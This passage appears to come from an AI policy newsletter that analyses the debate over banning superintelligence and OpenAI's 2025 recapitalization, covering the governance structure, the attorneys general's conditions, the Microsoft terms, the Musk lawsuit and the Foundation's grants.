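Dean Ball, the policy analyst whom issue 64 quoted on rare earths, helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and became the Statement's best-known critic. He made his case in a debate with Tegmark, which The Cognitive Revolution published as *Superintelligence*.

Ball first argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would also cover systems people want. He imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, sped up science (including AI research) and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't think it would necessarily be dangerous. He said lawmakers couldn't distinguish it from a dangerous system, so in practice they would pick a future model number and ban that.

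Tegmark replied that the law wouldn't have to define superintelligence at all. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons, and make each company show independent experts that its system was safe enough. He compared this with drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't have a special rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs, as thalidomide did. It asks for evidence about all the side effects. (Tegmark also said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies. In fact the FDA had refused to approve it, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in other countries, which is a better argument for regulators than the one he gave.)

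This deals with much of the problem of definition, but it departs from the Statement. As Ball pointed out, Tegmark was now describing a licensing system. The Statement would forbid superintelligence until scientists broadly agree and the public is strongly in favour. Under a licence, a panel of experts approves one company's product without consulting the public, just as drug regulators don't require public support for a medicine. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from the printing press to the mobile phone, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions, and the question is hard to answer for public buy-in.

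Ball also doubted licensing because aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. They check many narrower claims, for example that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard. Tegmark agreed, and said that an AI company could likewise choose its own way of supporting an overall safety claim. But engineers can write a standard for turbine blades because they know how blades fail. Tegmark himself says scientists have no idea how to control something vastly smarter than people, so an inspector would have little to check yet. Tegmark sees that as a reason to withhold the licence. His licensing system would therefore work as a ban for now, and some of Ball's objections to a ban would apply to it too.

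### Can scientists show that it is safe without building it?

Ball's other main objection concerns how the prohibition could be lifted. He argued that researchers can't settle whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and would have to build at least large parts of it and test them somewhere secure. If everyone else is banned from doing so, one officially approved group would do the work, perhaps a cartel of governments. The Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his view that this would be "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", since governments already have armies and police. He also doubts that countries would cooperate on a ban.

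The argument is strongest against anyone who expects the first condition to be met soon. Researchers can learn a good deal from experiments on weaker systems, but a method that controls a weak system might fail on a much stronger one. A strict ban could therefore prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

Ball's argument is less persuasive as a case against prohibition. If nobody can tell whether a superintelligence is safe until it exists, companies racing to build one can't tell either. Countries could also decide not to build it, so a government monopoly isn't the only alternative to the race. Ball came close to accepting this. In a later exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever", and that "until proven safe" was what worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI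 researcher who had signed the Statement, because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Ball's point about definitions, since a permanent ban would need a legal definition as much as a temporary one.

International cooperation is the hardest part, and the Statement's supporters have not solved it. The technology critic Tristan Harris pointed to an understanding between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. That shows China and the United States can agree about AI, but the understanding required neither to give up much. Forgoing superintelligence could mean losing a large military and economic advantage, with no easy way to check that the other side had done the same. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the Statement, conceded that a ban in only one country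 would carry competitive risks.

### Is a demand without a plan worth signing?

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Ball by defending the statement's vagueness. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argued that a statement of values creates common knowledge, and that specific plans can come afterwards. Common knowledge here means that people learn how many others share their view, and that those others know it too. Alexander also questioned Ball's assumption about what form a ban would take, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

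There is some historical support. Ball accepted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery "makes sense, I suppose", and Tegmark added that reformers demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied, correctly, that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. An inspector can see a child working at a loom, but can't tell by looking at a half-trained model whether it will become superintelligent. That difference affects how well a law would work, but the early campaigners against child labour didn't have a finished law either.

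Alexander's defence works for the Statement as a first step. Researchers have since done some of the detailed work, describing what such a prohibition could look like in practice. It is unclear whether the signatories would support any particular version. In the quotations FLI published at the launch, Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and Moore called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary, while Bengio spoke of how to "safely advance toward" it. Russell wanted safety requirements. A law that satisfied Bengio might well disappoint Fry. Ball had said that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign", and he is probably right about many of the signatories.

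### What happened to the demand in 2026?

FLI turned to more ordinary politics in February 2026, when it launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules. In March a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups published a statement of shared "pro-human" principles, which FLI announced. These principles set out aims for AI in general, so they are much broader than the Statement on Superintelligence's single demand.

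In August, employees of AI laboratories published a letter calling for the ability to control how fast the most advanced models develop. This is a weaker demand than a prohibition, because an industry that is able to slow down can still choose not to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. FLI's 2023 letter had asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its December 2026 response to Amodei that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is one company's voluntary decision about one model, and it doesn't depend on scientific consensus or public approval.

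In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a speech that the UK Prime Minister's Office published in November 2026, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The emphasis on control resembles the Statement's first condition, but Burnham proposed rules for developing AI rather than a ban on superintelligence, so a company that satisfied the checks could build one whether or not the public wanted it.

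## What did OpenAI's recapitalization change?

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, a change in who owns what kind of stake in a company. Issue 65 of the newsletter covered the news in one line the next day. OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept control of the business. It gave up its claim on profits above a cap and received 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold. Two state attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal after winning conditions on safety.

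On paper, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has strong powers over the company, but almost the same people run both.

### The structure it replaced

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, governed by the nonprofit, to expand its research, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their investment. With a hypothetical cap of 20 times, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $200 million. The nonprofit was entitled to any returns above the caps, so if AGI made the company extremely rich, most of the wealth would go to a charity.

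This was an awkward offer to investors. Fortune (2025) described ordinary shares, and possibly more say for shareholders, as critical to raising the billions that new models and data centres cost.

In 2024 OpenAI planned to lift the cap. Its original proposal would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Her job as the state's chief legal officer includes representing the beneficiaries of charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charities that hold assets there, and the two offices worked together.

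OpenAI reversed the plan in May 2025. The nonprofit would stay in control, and the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation. Jennings's office credits its own "engagement and prompting", along with Bonta's, for the reversal. That account favors the office, but OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, broadly agrees with it. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes as a result of the talks. OpenAI also had to satisfy Microsoft, its largest investor. Fortune reported that those negotiations took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the deal.

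### How can 26% of the shares carry control?

Taylor valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, and Microsoft (2025) valued its 27% stake at about $135 billion. Both figures imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

| Owner at closing | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

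These percentages determine how the owners share the company's value, but the Foundation controls the board through a special class of shares called Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that Bonta's office signed with OpenAI, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds those shares. Until then, the other owners can't appoint any directors, even though they hold 74% of the company, and a larger stake wouldn't change that.

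Because of the Class N shares, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors. Without that last veto, the company could dilute the Foundation's power by issuing new voting shares.

The memorandum is less definite about removing directors. It calls the power to appoint them "sole" but doesn't use that word for the power to remove them, so other shareholders might have some way to remove a director, although they couldn't choose the replacement. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, which would end its control.

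The Foundation's right to more shares is a warrant, which lets it buy shares later at a set price. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the higher the price. A tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The Foundation's existing shares would then be worth $1.3 trillion, so the warrant helps only if the Foundation is already extremely rich.

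### What did the attorneys general obtain?

For decisions on safety and security, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The usual balancing of profit and public purpose doesn't apply to these decisions. Both attorneys general list this requirement among their conditions.

The rule is strict but hard to apply. The mission is broad enough that directors could defend releasing a risky model by arguing, for example, that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival took the lead. If their real motive was money, they would be breaking the rule, but an outsider would struggle to prove it.

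The Safety and Security Committee is a more practical safeguard. It belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California's memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The restriction covers only the chair, and every other Foundation director joined the company's board when the deal closed. Any other committee members were therefore also responsible for the business.

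Bonta's office gets 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice gives the office time to go to court but no veto, and the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware obtained advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

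| Condition | Who can act if OpenAI breaks it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the directors and holds vetoes | The Foundation, through its Class N shares; California; Delaware |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | California; Delaware |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; California; Delaware |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | California |
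| Annual public report and regular meetings | California |

California has a clearer route to enforcement than Delaware. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta's agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI having provided accurate and complete information. Delaware's announcement doesn't name a court, but Jennings can sue on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries. She has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum and would have to rely on the two officials to enforce it.

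Enforcement will be easiest when a breach is obvious, such as a missed notice or a release the committee had forbidden. A judge would find it much harder to enforce OpenAI's promise to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers.

### What happened to the AGI clause?

Under the original terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from announcing AGI and Microsoft from disputing it. The October 2025 agreement gave the final decision to an independent panel of experts, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel would use a definition in the contract rather than a public test such as the AGI Score. The companies' announcement included neither the definition nor the names of any experts.

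OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the expert panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then too, or after 2030 if that came sooner. But Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and it now covered models built after AGI. Extending the licence to those models was probably a bigger change than the panel, because OpenAI could no longer withhold its most important technology from Microsoft by declaring AGI.

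On 27 April 2026, six months into the arrangement, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced its main terms with those set out in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever the technology does |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
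| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | Through Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI, with a few exceptions | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
| Confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 | The announcement doesn't mention them |

OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a cap that the companies did not disclose, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the AGI clause through successive documents and took the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" to mean that the clause no longer applied. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, read it the same way. Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" that September, but this did not affect the revenue payments.

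The change meant that Microsoft no longer had to worry that an early verdict on AGI would stop the payments, and OpenAI knew that they would end in 2030 even if AGI had not arrived. OpenAI also had a pressing reason to want freedom to choose its cloud providers, because Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in it and OpenAI had agreed to use Amazon's chips. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

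### Did the charity get a fair price?

The old cap mattered most if OpenAI succeeded enormously. Once investors had reached their limits, every further dollar of profit would have belonged to the nonprofit. Now about 26 cents of it does, before counting the warrant. In return, the Foundation owns shares that were immediately valuable, which Taylor called "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a good trade if OpenAI becomes a large, ordinary technology company, but a much worse one if AGI brings in the sort of wealth the cap was meant to redirect.

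Neither attorney general's document includes a valuation of what the nonprofit gave up, so outsiders can't check the price. OpenAI says independent financial advisers assisted the board, which approved the terms unanimously. Jennings's office hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. Bonta's office relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The AI news site Transformer, in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, said questions remained about whether the deal was fair and how well the safeguards would work.

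The other main complaint is that the two boards overlap. The Foundation had eight directors at closing, and seven of them, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. This meant that mostly the same people ran the company and were responsible for holding it to its mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

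Weissman overstates this a little. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after employees threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board's legal power was real, but such power is hard to use against a company whose staff and investors object.

OpenAI defends the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The attorneys general accepted most of the overlap but required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. That still allowed six of the original eight directors to serve on both boards. California also required annual training for shared directors on their duties to each board. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that David Vélez, the founder of Nubank, and the banker Robin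 Vince have joined OpenAI's "boards", so they may have added to the overlap.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, made a related complaint in court, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the outcome to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company needed the restructuring to compete with Google DeepMind.

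On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

OpenAI won on timing, and the court did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would have to overturn the finding on timing before anyone considered the question of the trust. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested this would be difficult,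 because the timing was a factual question and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to reopen such questions.

### What has the Foundation done with its stake?

The Foundation announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. It didn't set a deadline. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, the full commitment would take 25 years. Fortune (2026) reported that the money would go to life sciences and health, and to limiting AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's.

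The Foundation's first accounts since the deal show that its grants were small relative to its wealth. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of those holdings. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had held the new shares for only two months and shares in a private company are hard to sell.

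Spending has since picked up. In December 2026 the Chinese business site TMTPost reported in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. That would fulfil Taylor's promise if it referred to grants approved, but not yet if it referred to money paid. One programme, the People-First AI Fund, awarded $50 million in October to 163 American nonprofits, which may choose any AI tools or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

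OpenAI's value has also grown, and OPB put it at $852 billion in May 2026. A 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion at that value, but the Foundation's percentage falls whenever the company issues shares to new investors, unless the Foundation receives some too. In June OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a possible stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

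A stock market listing could further reduce the Foundation's percentage stake without weakening its control, because the power to appoint directors depends on the Class N shares. A listing would require 21 days' notice to California only if it involved a change of control or a change to those shares' rights.
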